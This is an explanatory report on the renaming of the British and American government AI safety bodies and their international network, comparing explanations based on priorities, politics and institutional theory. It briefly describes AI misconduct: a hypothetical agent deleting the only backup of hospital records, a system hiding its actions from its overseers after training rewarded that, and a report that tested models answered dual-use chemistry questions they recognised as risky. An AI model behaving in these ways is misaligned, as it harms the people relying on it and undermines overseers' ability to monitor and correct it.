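# Renaming Government AI Safety Bodies: Security, Standards, Evaluation and Measurement

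## The government AI bodies and what they have been called

Several governments run small technical units that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and study the harm they might do. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023 and called both AI Safety Institutes. In 2025, both units and the international network they belong to dropped the word "safety" from their names. The American unit changed its name again in autumn 2026. Ministers, officials and outside observers have explained the changes differently, and they disagree most about whether the work changed too.

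This report uses fixed labels because the bodies' names keep changing. An "AI safety body" is any government unit of this kind, whatever its current name. "The British institute" is the one in London, under both of its institute names. "The American centre" is the unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. "The network" is the group that links these two with their counterparts elsewhere.

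### What an AI safety body does

When the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, they described themselves as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and that suggest remedies. The network's mission statement (2024) named four areas of joint work, of which testing is the most visible to outsiders. The other three are research, shared guidance, such as on how to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

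In a typical test, staff choose a danger, such as a model helping a beginner make a toxic chemical, and write questions or tasks that would reveal the ability if the model has it. They get the model from its developer, sometimes before release, or download it if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that the American centre evaluated in April 2026 according to NIST, has published weights. Staff run the tasks, compare the scores with those of human experts or other models, and try to get round the model's safeguards. They give the results to officials and the developer, and publish some of them.

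One recent example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the American centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Experts put together 600 questions on "dual-use" chemistry, meaning knowledge that can serve good or bad ends, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about two thirds. The result on safeguards was more worrying, because models often recognised a question as potentially dual-use and answered it anyway. The government chose the subject and Scale built the test, but any decision about what to do with the scores stays with the government.

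Neither the British institute nor the American centre is a regulator, and companies give them access under voluntary agreements. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the American centre has recently moved closer to official decisions and has a role in the Trump administration's framework for testing the most capable models before release.

Both founding announcements came in the first two days of November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and much stronger models had followed within months. Nearly everything governments knew about these systems' abilities came from the companies that built them. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that the companies should not be left to assess themselves, and that only governments could properly assess the risks to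 national security. In Washington, President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October directing NIST to write guidelines for AI testing, and Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London two days later.

### The names and their dates

| Body | Name | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 |
| | Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 |
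| | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | 2 November 2023 |
| | AI Security Institute (AISI) | 14 February 2025 |
| American centre | US AI Safety Institute | 1 November 2023 (announced) |
| | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
| | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026, by 12 October |
| The network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 21 November 2024 |
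| | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |

The British body had already changed its name twice before it dropped "safety" in 2025. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million of initial funding. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses. In September the taskforce replaced "foundation model" in its name with "frontier AI", a looser term for the most capable systems of the day. In November it became a permanent institute and added "safety" to its name. The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired it throughout. The word "safety" stayed in the name for a little over fifteen months, and the body kept the abbreviation AISI after dropping it. Given this history, a new name for this body does not necessarily mean a new purpose.

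The American body nearly kept "safety" in its name. At the end of May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration was about to adopt the new name in that headline, and that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Within days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST (2025) included the change in its June announcements. Somebody evidently reconsidered the word "safety" at a late stage, but the reason is not on record. The draft suggests that the body's duties and its name were, to some degree, decided separately.

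The third American name, CAISSI, has a different origin. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). The order did not change the legal definition of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In official American prose, "super intelligence" or "SI" therefore now means any AI system, while elsewhere it usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October. The timing and the wording both suggest that the order caused the change.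 If so, the change had nothing to do with safety, a word that had been dropped from the centre's name sixteen months earlier.

The network also changed its name in December 2025, after its ten members met in San Diego: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, also named Britain as the coordinator. The new name dropped both "safety" and "institutes". Dropping "institutes", at least, made the name more accurate, since some members had always taken part through government offices with other titles.

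### What the words mean

Safety means protection from harm of any origin, including accidents, design faults, systems that act against their developers' intentions, and deliberate harm. Security covers only deliberate harm by adversaries, such as a criminal who uses a model to write convincing fraud messages or a state that uses one to break into a power company's network.

Some risks fall under safety but not security. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to free up disk space and the agent deletes the only backup of the patient records. In a more serious case, a system learns to hide what it is doing from its overseers because doing so helped it score well in training. Neither case involves an attacker, so a body that took "security" literally could ignore both.

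In practice, the line between safety and security is less clear. "Security" can mean protecting an AI system from attackers, or protecting the public from attackers who have an AI system. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, separates attacks on AI systems from harm caused by "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The British government, by contrast, made misuse the centre of what it called security. The same test can also inform both kinds of work. If staff find that a model can break into a well-defended computer network, they learn about what a criminal could do with it and what the model could do if it acted without instructions. A body that runs cyber tests may therefore be working on safety, security or both.

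The remaining words in the new names refer to activities. Evaluation is testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. It addresses the risk that a system has a dangerous ability nobody has looked for. Measurement is the science of making such tests valid, repeatable and comparable, and it addresses the risk of misleading scores. A model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is, which is why Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that governments need their own tests that models have never seen. Measuring danger also requires assessing "uplift", the help that a model adds to what a person already knows, which a score on a chemistry test does not show. The American centre is still taking public comments, until February 2027, on a draft about how to evaluate uplift.

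Standards are agreed written ways of doing something, and the ones that concern AI safety bodies are mostly voluntary. They deal with risks that come from everybody doing things differently. For example, when an AI system causes damage, its developer, the company that deployed it and the customer may each assume that one of the others will respond. After its workshop, NIST listed this confusion over responsibilities among the topics for future work.

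The renamings made different kinds of change. Changing "safety" to "security" replaces a broad aim with a narrower one. Changing "safety" to "measurement, evaluation and science" removes the aim and leaves the method, so the purpose of the measurement is no longer clear from the name. A body could measure a model's ability to help a poisoner, or its market position against Chinese rivals, with equal rigour. "Innovation", which appears in both of the later American names, adds an aim that may conflict with caution.

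### Did the work change?

The question is whether the work programmes of these bodies changed, and if so, whether they changed because of the new names, before them, or regardless of them. There are three competing explanations for the renamings. The first is that governments had new priorities and chose names to announce them. The second is that the names were aimed chiefly at governments that had come to distrust the word "safety", above all the Trump administration. The third is that the bodies had worked on weapons, cyberattacks and testing methods from the start, and the new names merely describe them better.

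Official statements are not enough to decide between these. In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, promised that the institute's work would not change but also announced a new criminal misuse team for it. Lutnick presented his renaming as a break with the past, while the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the old core mission continuing under a new name, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

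Five kinds of record are more useful. The text of a body's mandate is the easiest to compare line by line, but it is also the easiest to change without affecting the work, or to leave unchanged as the work shifts. The duties that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists today are almost word for word those that Lutnick's department published in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Teams and staff are better evidence, including which groups a body opens or closes, whom it hires, and to whom they report. Funding is even harder to misrepresent, since a government seldom keeps funding a subject it has lost interest in. Tests and publications show which risks the staff spent their time on, but they can mislead when a body stops publishing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American centre has stopped publishing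 its research, but the centre could still be doing a great deal of work or very little. The fifth record is the list of companies, ministries, intelligence agencies and foreign partners with which a body actually works.

The timing of changes can help distinguish the three readings. If a government chose a new name to announce new priorities, the teams, money and tests should shift at about the same time or soon after. If the new name described the work more accurately, the tests should already have been about weapons and cyberattacks while "safety" was still in the title. If the name was meant to reassure, the work could continue much as before, with the largest changes in speeches and press releases.

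Dates need careful handling, though, for two reasons. First, both countries changed governments between the founding and the renaming, Britain in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025. A new government may change a body's name and its work for the same reason, in which case neither change caused the other, even if both came on the same day. Second, a test published shortly after a renaming may well result from decisions that staff made under the old name. Scale and the American centre announced their partnership in February 2025, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. It became CAISI that June and CAISSI in autumn 2026. DualChem, the first test to come out of the agreement, appeared on 28 October 2026, twenty months after the announcement.

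## The view that the new names announced new priorities

The simplest explanation of the renamings is that both governments had decided to put less effort into protecting the public from AI's wider effects and more into national security and economic competition, and chose names to match. Some critics also expected the names themselves to shift the work in that direction.

### Two visions of governance

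Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and former IBM executive, responded the day after Howard Lutnick announced the name CAISI in June 2025. He welcomed the commitment to standards, which he had long considered the first step towards safeguards, and urged Congress to fund the centre permanently. But he worried about the announcement's emphasis on security. In his account, security covers technical and operational matters, such as whether a model contains a hidden back door, while safety can also cover what happens when people and institutions use a system. He judged that concern with the effects of use was "out of fashion" in Washington.

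A month later, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) made the case more bluntly, describing a pivot between two competing visions of AI governance. One prioritises long-term risk and public accountability, and the other innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The paper placed the old institute in the first because it had started from the premise that AI must be safe to be beneficial. Besides Lutnick's complaints about regulation, the paper cited OpenAI's March 2025 request that the government "reimagine" the institute as a single "front door" through which AI developers could deal with federal agencies. In June, Lutnick's department made the centre industry's main point of contact. That closely matches OpenAI's request, although a body that depends on voluntary access to models needs good relations with their developers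 under either vision.

Carvão and colleagues also analysed the 10,068 public comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan. Close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. Among submissions from the largest technology companies, 41% supported accelerationism, the view that AI should be developed as fast as possible. The respondents chose to write in, and the figures are better evidence of who liked the new direction than of what the centre would do.

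### What the critics expected to lose

British critics could be more specific because the institute's original remit was wide. In 2023 Rishi Sunak asked it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Bias here means unfair treatment of some groups of people, for example by recruitment software that marks down women's applications. The institute had also invited grant applications on such subjects, according to Meyer (2025) in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. When the government announced the new name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

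Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, said he was "deeply concerned" by this exclusion and could not tell who would take on the work. He also said the government still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, in a statement reproduced at length in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact argued that if the government stopped asking what data goes into AI models, the most powerful internet platforms would decide this themselves.

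UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* (2025) quotes the department's reply that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". This can be consistent with the critics' view, since a subject can appear in a body's remit and grant calls without ever being a high priority. If that was the case here, the critics lost a promise they could hold the government to, but perhaps little actual research.

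In the United States, the same loss may have begun before the renaming, while the institute still had "safety" in its name. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes the workshop that NIST held in November 2023 to plan the institute, where the proposed working groups included one on Society and Technology. Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research organisation Data & Society, asked for all the groups to take up civil society's concerns, since bias can affect how people test a model as well as how they use it. The organisers did not adopt the suggestion, and Society and Technology became Safety & Security. Oduro sees this as part of a decade-long shift she objects to, in which the preferred word went from "ethical" to "trustworthy", "responsible", "safe" and finally "secure". Her history supports the idea that vocabulary follows priorities.

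The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, feared that the British institute would do security work badly. In AI Now's statement of February 2025, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence. She pointed out that such models have weaknesses, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these dangers, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear a model for military use before it was ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

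*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), published two months later, explains how loose wording could do this kind of damage. "Duty holders", the defence term for people responsible for managing a risk, rely on safety terms with established meanings, so an evaluator who uses those terms loosely can lead them to approve a system that only looks safe. The paper also argues that putting security threats above safety hazards is self-defeating, because the two interact. A flaw that lets an attacker into a targeting system can also cause it to pick the wrong target with no attacker involved.

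The critics do not agree on what governments were turning away from. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI testing, compares the renamings with the titles of the international AI summits, which went from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It finds that each change had a separate cause, but that all of them moved away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release as the main public theme. Birtwistle and Oduro made nearly the opposite complaint, that everyday harms were losing priority to threats against the state. If the British institute dropped its research on bias and doubled its tests for help with biological weapons, Birtwistle would be right about how its work changed, and *Position* could be right only about its public message.

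Not everyone who cared about the name wanted "safety" back. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in adopting AI. She thought the government was "doubling down" on a focus the institute already had, which fits poorly with the view that the new name announced new priorities.

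### A record of a decision

Carvão and colleagues make two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the way people describe institutions "reflects" how they understand those institutions' purpose, which makes a name a record of something already decided. The second is that the new name "codifies governing intent", which implies that the name itself, like a code, affects what people do afterwards.

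There is good evidence that both governments changed course before they changed the names. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) reports that a month before the British renaming, Keir Starmer's government published a plan for AI that scarcely mentioned safety. In the week of the renaming, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI, and Peter Kyle called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress" in a statement to Axios (2025). In Washington, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January. By 20 February, more than three months before Lutnick announced the new name, Fortune (2025) was reporting on possible cuts at the American centre. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the cuts would severely damage the government's capacity to study AI safety.

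The administration acted on the new American priorities soon after the announcement. In July 2025 its AI Action Plan directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, an instruction that the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) later quoted in a letter to Lutnick. The centre was told to look for one kind of political slant in a rival country's models at a time when bias as a harm to citizens had fallen out of favour.

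An early draft described by Axios is evidence against reading the American name as a faithful record of priorities. The draft kept "safety" in the name and left the duties largely unchanged. Unless the duties changed before the final version, the removal of the word reveals little about the programme.

### How a name could change later work

The claim that a name has effects of its own depends on several steps, and each could fail.

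A name affects a body's work most directly through recruitment, because a small technical body can do only what its staff know how to do. A security institute is less likely than a safety institute to attract a social scientist who studies how chatbots sway voters, and more likely to attract a specialist in network attacks. After a few rounds of hiring, its staff know more about attacks and less about persuasion. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, by the law scholar Rachovitsa (2025), reports that in the United States NIST told scientists who partner with the centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members. Such an order would work whatever the centre was called, but it suggests that officials also thought these words affect who joins.

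The name may also affect which ministries become partners. A defence or interior ministry can easily justify working with a security institute, and it brings data, money and questions that the institute's staff then spend time answering. The American record only weakly supports the idea that the name affects partnerships. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group for testing AI's national security risks that included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency. The group had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, when the institute was called CAISI, but these security agencies had joined while it was still called a safety institute, so the old name had not kept them away.

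Outsiders with other concerns may find it harder to be heard. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the British renaming gave affected members of the public fewer ways to challenge the institute. Campaigners against biased welfare software could once tell the institute that it was neglecting its purpose. Now that its name refers to security, it can reply that their complaint is outside its remit.

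A minister can give the same answer, which matters when budgets are tight. In a letter of 24 February 2025 to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias and pointed her to other programmes in his department. Once a minister has set that limit, a successor who wants to fund work beyond it has to explain why a security institute needs it, while a project on cyberattacks would not need that explanation. However, Kyle set the limit when he chose the name, so his letter does not show that the name led him to set it.

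The last step is a change in what staff propose. Staff who expect a project to be refused tend not to propose it, and they describe the projects they do propose in approved words. This step is the hardest to check because there is no record of proposals that nobody wrote. Rachovitsa found that the British institute's public materials had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped phrases such as "unequal outcomes". The institute may have relabelled the same research or begun to do different research. "Impacts" suggests studying what AI does to people, while "resilience" suggests studying how well they withstand it.

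If all of these steps hold, they reinforce one another. New staff propose the kind of work they know, partners ask for more of it, and the published results attract applicants with similar expertise. A determined director or a protected budget could interrupt this process at any point.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese technical vocabulary, notes that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the British renaming is hard to convey in Chinese. The paper treats the renaming as evidence that the two English words are used differently to sort risks and define missions. This interpretation is plausible, but it assumes that the British government chose the word for its meaning, which is part of what the critics need to prove.

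### Did the critics judge too soon?

One objection is that the critics inferred from the new wording that the work had changed, before any new work existed. Meyer's article appeared on the evening of the British announcement, and Birtwistle's comments followed within a day. Carvão's first piece appeared one day after Lutnick's statement.

The critics had evidence beyond the new names. The British government had explicitly ruled out a focus on bias and announced new arrangements with the Home Office, and Lutnick's department had told the centre to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. Birtwistle was also cautious, saying that the government "appears to be pivoting" and that the institute "might" be focusing on a narrower set of risks. An explicit exclusion is reasonable evidence about future work, especially when a minister repeats it to Parliament.

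The name was a much less reliable guide to the institute's priorities on subjects that ministers had not excluded. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for AI "running amok". Eleven days later, Kyle told Onwurah in a letter that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. In *AI Security Institute*, his statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) said the institute would be "critical" to dealing with such risks. He was using "security" to include a danger that falls outside the word's strict meaning.

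### What should have happened a year later

If the new names announced new priorities, we can predict what each kind of record should show. A fair time to check these predictions is a year after each renaming, which is February 2026 for the British institute and June 2026 for the American centre.

| Record | Prediction | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Duties concerning social harms disappear | The old duties survive under the new title |
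| Teams and staff | Teams on AI's social effects shrink or close, and new posts go to specialists in weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Teams on social effects keep their people |
| Funding | New money goes to security and competition, and grants on bias and misinformation end | Grants cover the same range as before |
| Tests and publications | Fewer studies of bias and manipulation and, in the United States, more comparisons with Chinese models | The mix of subjects stays the same |
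| Partners | More defence, police and intelligence agencies, and fewer civil society groups | The list of partners hardly changes |

If all five were confirmed, that would show that priorities changed, but not that the names themselves had any effect. If a name only records a decision, the changes should come soon after the announcement and stay within what ministers ordered. If it also shapes the work, the changes should continue after the orders stop and spread to subjects that no minister mentioned.

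The third American name could help to separate the two, because it came from a government-wide change of vocabulary and left the centre's listed duties almost unchanged. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order's stated purpose was to reflect AI's capabilities and the "limitless opportunities" they create. Jason Blazakis argues in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) that the phrase commits the government to more than a label, because it brings Trump into the dispute over whether machines cleverer than people would lead to utopia or disaster. If names shape work, the centre should gradually pay more attention to what AI can achieve and less to what can go wrong, without any new instruction, but two months is too short a time to tell. Even the vocabulary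 has spread unevenly so far. Giella found "AI" in half of the 12 science projects that the Department of Energy listed in an announcement about "Super Intelligence".

In Britain, the best test of whether the new name changed priorities is research on systems that escape human control, because Kyle's letter kept that subject while the strict meaning of "security" excludes it. If the research shrank despite the letter, the name would be a plausible cause. If it grew, the minister's instructions would seem to have mattered more than the name.

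## The view that the new names were chosen to reassure sceptical governments

Another explanation is that the new names were meant to reassure sceptical governments and had little to do with the work. By early 2025 the word "safety" had become a liability with the Trump administration. On this view, the people who ran or defended AI safety bodies gave up the word to keep the staff, the tests and the access to models. Critics who took the new names for statements of policy would then have misread their purpose.

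### Paris, February 2025

By February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Summit had become the AI Action Summit, hosted by France. US Vice President JD Vance drew attention to the change in Paris. In *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". His main target was regulation. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an admiring article from the free-market R Street Institute, describes the speech as a rejection of European-style rules that put precaution first. Neither the British institute nor the American centre had the power to make such rules, so they could drop the word "safety" without giving up any of their work.

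At the summit, about sixty countries, including China, France and India, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign, and Britain renamed its institute three days later.

The two governments seem to have objected to different things, although their joint refusal looks like coordination. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the British government agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. Washington gave no official reasons, though City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* mentions reports that American officials disliked some of the wording, which included "sustainable and inclusive AI". The Law Gazette concluded that the two had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". If Britain wanted the declaration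 to cover security more fully, the name "AI Security Institute" fitted its own complaint at least as well as Vance's.

### The case that the names were cover

Britain had good reason to care what Washington thought, because many of the models its institute most needed to test came from American companies, which gave access voluntarily and could withdraw it. That access has since become more valuable. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and they treat such access as a source of national security and growth. In the week of the Paris summit, Peter Kyle called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM. He then announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, where much of the audience works in foreign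 and defence ministries, and spoke of protecting the citizens of Britain's allies as well as its own.

Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) cites Politico, which noticed that new wording on the institute's website matched themes in Vance's speech, although Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presented the renaming as an attempt to align better with the United States. A London Business School commentary concluded that the government had "clearly listened to Vance".

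Vance's speech can hardly be the whole cause, because the British announcement included a criminal misuse team shared with the Home Office, which two departments would struggle to arrange in three days. If Britain was responding to Washington, it was probably responding to Trump's election the previous November and to what his advisers had said about AI since then.

In the United States, the sceptics and the people who chose the new name belonged to the same government, so the reassurance view there is that officials who valued the centre were protecting it from their own colleagues. The centre did need protection. Axios (2025) reported in February that nobody from the centre had been invited to Paris and that the administration was about to dismiss probationary employees, who are recent hires with weak job protection. Most of the centre's staff were probationary because the centre was new.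 In the same article, a former senior Commerce official warned against being "allergic" to the word "safety". By the end of May, according to Axios, the centre had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary who renamed the centre, had warmly praised NIST, and its AI work in particular, at his confirmation hearing in January 2025, as Fortune noted. He was not hostile to the centre's scientists, and for someone in his position, keeping them and changing the name was an obvious compromise.

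Members of Congress had drafted much the same compromise before Trump was elected. In September 2024 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a bill to set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The name left out "safety", but the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) gives the centre's purpose as research into the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, described the bill in almost the same words. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Center for AI Policy endorsed it. The bill is the best evidence that American politicians thought a body could work on safety without having the word in its name. It does not explain why the sponsors left the word out, and they may have wanted a name that covered more.

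Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also endorsed the bill, has made the case for continuity most plainly. MacKenzie reports in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that when Britain dropped "safety", ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the name could change but the work had to continue. In June 2025 Carson welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported, and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. He also asked Congress to give the centre enough money and authority. ARI wants such bodies to exist, and publicly congratulating an administration on keeping a mission makes it a little harder to drop. The statement is therefore better evidence of ARI's strategy than of the centre's work.

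Reporters with less at stake reached similar conclusions. Whitford (2025), in *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, attributed the American change to Republicans' dislike of the word "safety", which they associate with burdensome regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's primary role as "more or less the same", since it would still evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with companies and write guidance on security. Trade groups also saw continuity. The Information Technology Industry Council praised the "continued emphasis" on voluntary testing, according to CIO Dive. All of them were reacting to an announcement, so they could judge only the promised duties. Obernolte had seen more of the centre's record when he said at a January 2026 hearing, covered by MeriTalk, that it had performed "many of the same functions"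 under both administrations.

Some commentators agree that the new names were meant to reassure sceptical governments, but not that the work stayed the same. Meyer, writing in Fortune, thought that Britain was falling into line with Trump and that the institute had also dropped part of its work. A government can change both the name and the work to please an ally, so evidence that Washington was the intended audience does not show that the work continued.

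Private groups adapting to the same political change that month illustrate the difference between changing how work is described and changing the work itself. Tech Brew found that some AI safety advocates had begun to make their case in the administration's terms, such as strategic advantage over China, while asking for much the same policies. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, changed its work, announcing that it would back away from policy advocacy and instead build risk-management tools for its corporate members.

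### Should a new name reassure anyone?

Economists have a well-developed theory of when to believe a gesture like this. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers an employer who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. In its simplest example, a less able worker produces 1 and an able worker produces 2. Each unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker 0.5, and does not affect what either produces. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a set level and 1 to everyone else. If that level is 1.5 units, an able applicant spends 0.75 to gain 1, but a less able applicant would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. The employer can therefore infer ability from education, because less able applicants would lose money by imitating able ones. The same is true for any level between 1 and 2.

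To rename an institute, a government has to replace some signs, change a web address and face a few days of criticism. It could do this whether or not the institute had abandoned its research on uncontrollable AI, so the new name is weak evidence that the research has stopped. Closing the research team would be stronger evidence, because a government that secretly wanted the research would lose it.

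Messages that take no money or effort to send can still convey something, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a receiver acts on the sender's report. The sender wants the receiver to act as if the number were a fixed amount higher than it is. If that amount is 0.1, the sender can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If it is 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing from the message.

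If Britain wanted its institute to seem further from the old safety agenda than it was, a careful American official would have learned little from the new name. This is a real difficulty for the reassurance view, since any government could rename its institute without changing the agenda, and so the name alone should not reassure anyone.

One reply is that some of the sceptics objected to the word "safety" itself, so removing it met their objection without their having to infer anything. Another is that a new name gives friendly officials something to show their colleagues. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, may be an example. Roll Call (2026) reported that at the January 2026 hearing he celebrated the replacement of the old safety institute and also supported writing its successor into law. He might have found it harder to support such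 a law for a body called the Safety Institute. But the centre had backers in both parties before it was renamed, so it might have survived anyway.

### Keeping the name apart from the work

Even if the new names satisfied sceptics, the staff still had to continue work that the names no longer described. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how organisations manage this. Organisations adopt the titles, departments and procedures that their society expects, because these bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help the work. When the formal structure conflicts with the daily work, they let the two diverge, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, state goals vaguely, avoid close inspection and trust everyone to act in good faith.

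AI safety bodies partly fit this description. Few ministers could assess the tests their specialist staff run, and "standards and innovation" is vague enough to cover almost any of those tests. But decoupling works best when outsiders cannot see the work, and these bodies have published many of their results. If the American centre has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported, decoupling would be easier there, though the halt could also mean that its research programme is shrinking.

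The campaign for the term "super intelligence" is a small, well-documented case of decoupled language, since a company can say "SI" in Washington without changing anything it builds. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reports that some AI companies planned to say "SI" when they met the president or worked with the federal government, and that others did not expect the term to catch on anywhere else. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AI" by mistake at a White House event, corrected himself and promised to "get good at this".

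### What a new name should do to the odds

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much political pressure weakens a new name as evidence that a body's work has changed. Suppose that half of 200 AI safety bodies have changed their work, and that 80% of the changed bodies take a new name, compared with 10% of the unchanged ones. Of the 90 renamed bodies, 80 have changed, so a new name raises the probability that a body's work has changed from 50% to 89%.

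If a powerful government also dislikes the old name, and 60% of the unchanged bodies rename as a result, the number of renamed bodies rises to 140. Only the same 80 of them, or 57%, have changed.

| Situation | Changed bodies that rename | Unchanged bodies that rename | Chance that a renamed body has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No political pressure | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 89% |
| Political pressure | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 57% |
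| An order that binds every body | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |

The American centre's third name, CAISSI, belongs near the bottom row. Trump ordered the executive branch not even to "acknowledge" the term "artificial intelligence", Hendrix reports, and the State Department had already told diplomats to replace it in all their documents. Nothing about a body's work can be inferred from a name adopted under such an order.

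Pressure to rename weakens the evidence from a new name but does not reverse it. Even at 57%, a renamed body is slightly more likely than not to have changed its work, so anyone who believes that the work survived needs other evidence, from teams, budgets and tests. The starting odds may also favour the reassurance view too much, because a government that pushes bodies to change their names may push them to change their work as well. If 70% of the bodies had changed their work, with the same rates of renaming under pressure, the probability that a renamed body had changed its work would be 76%.

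### A name chosen as cover may bind later

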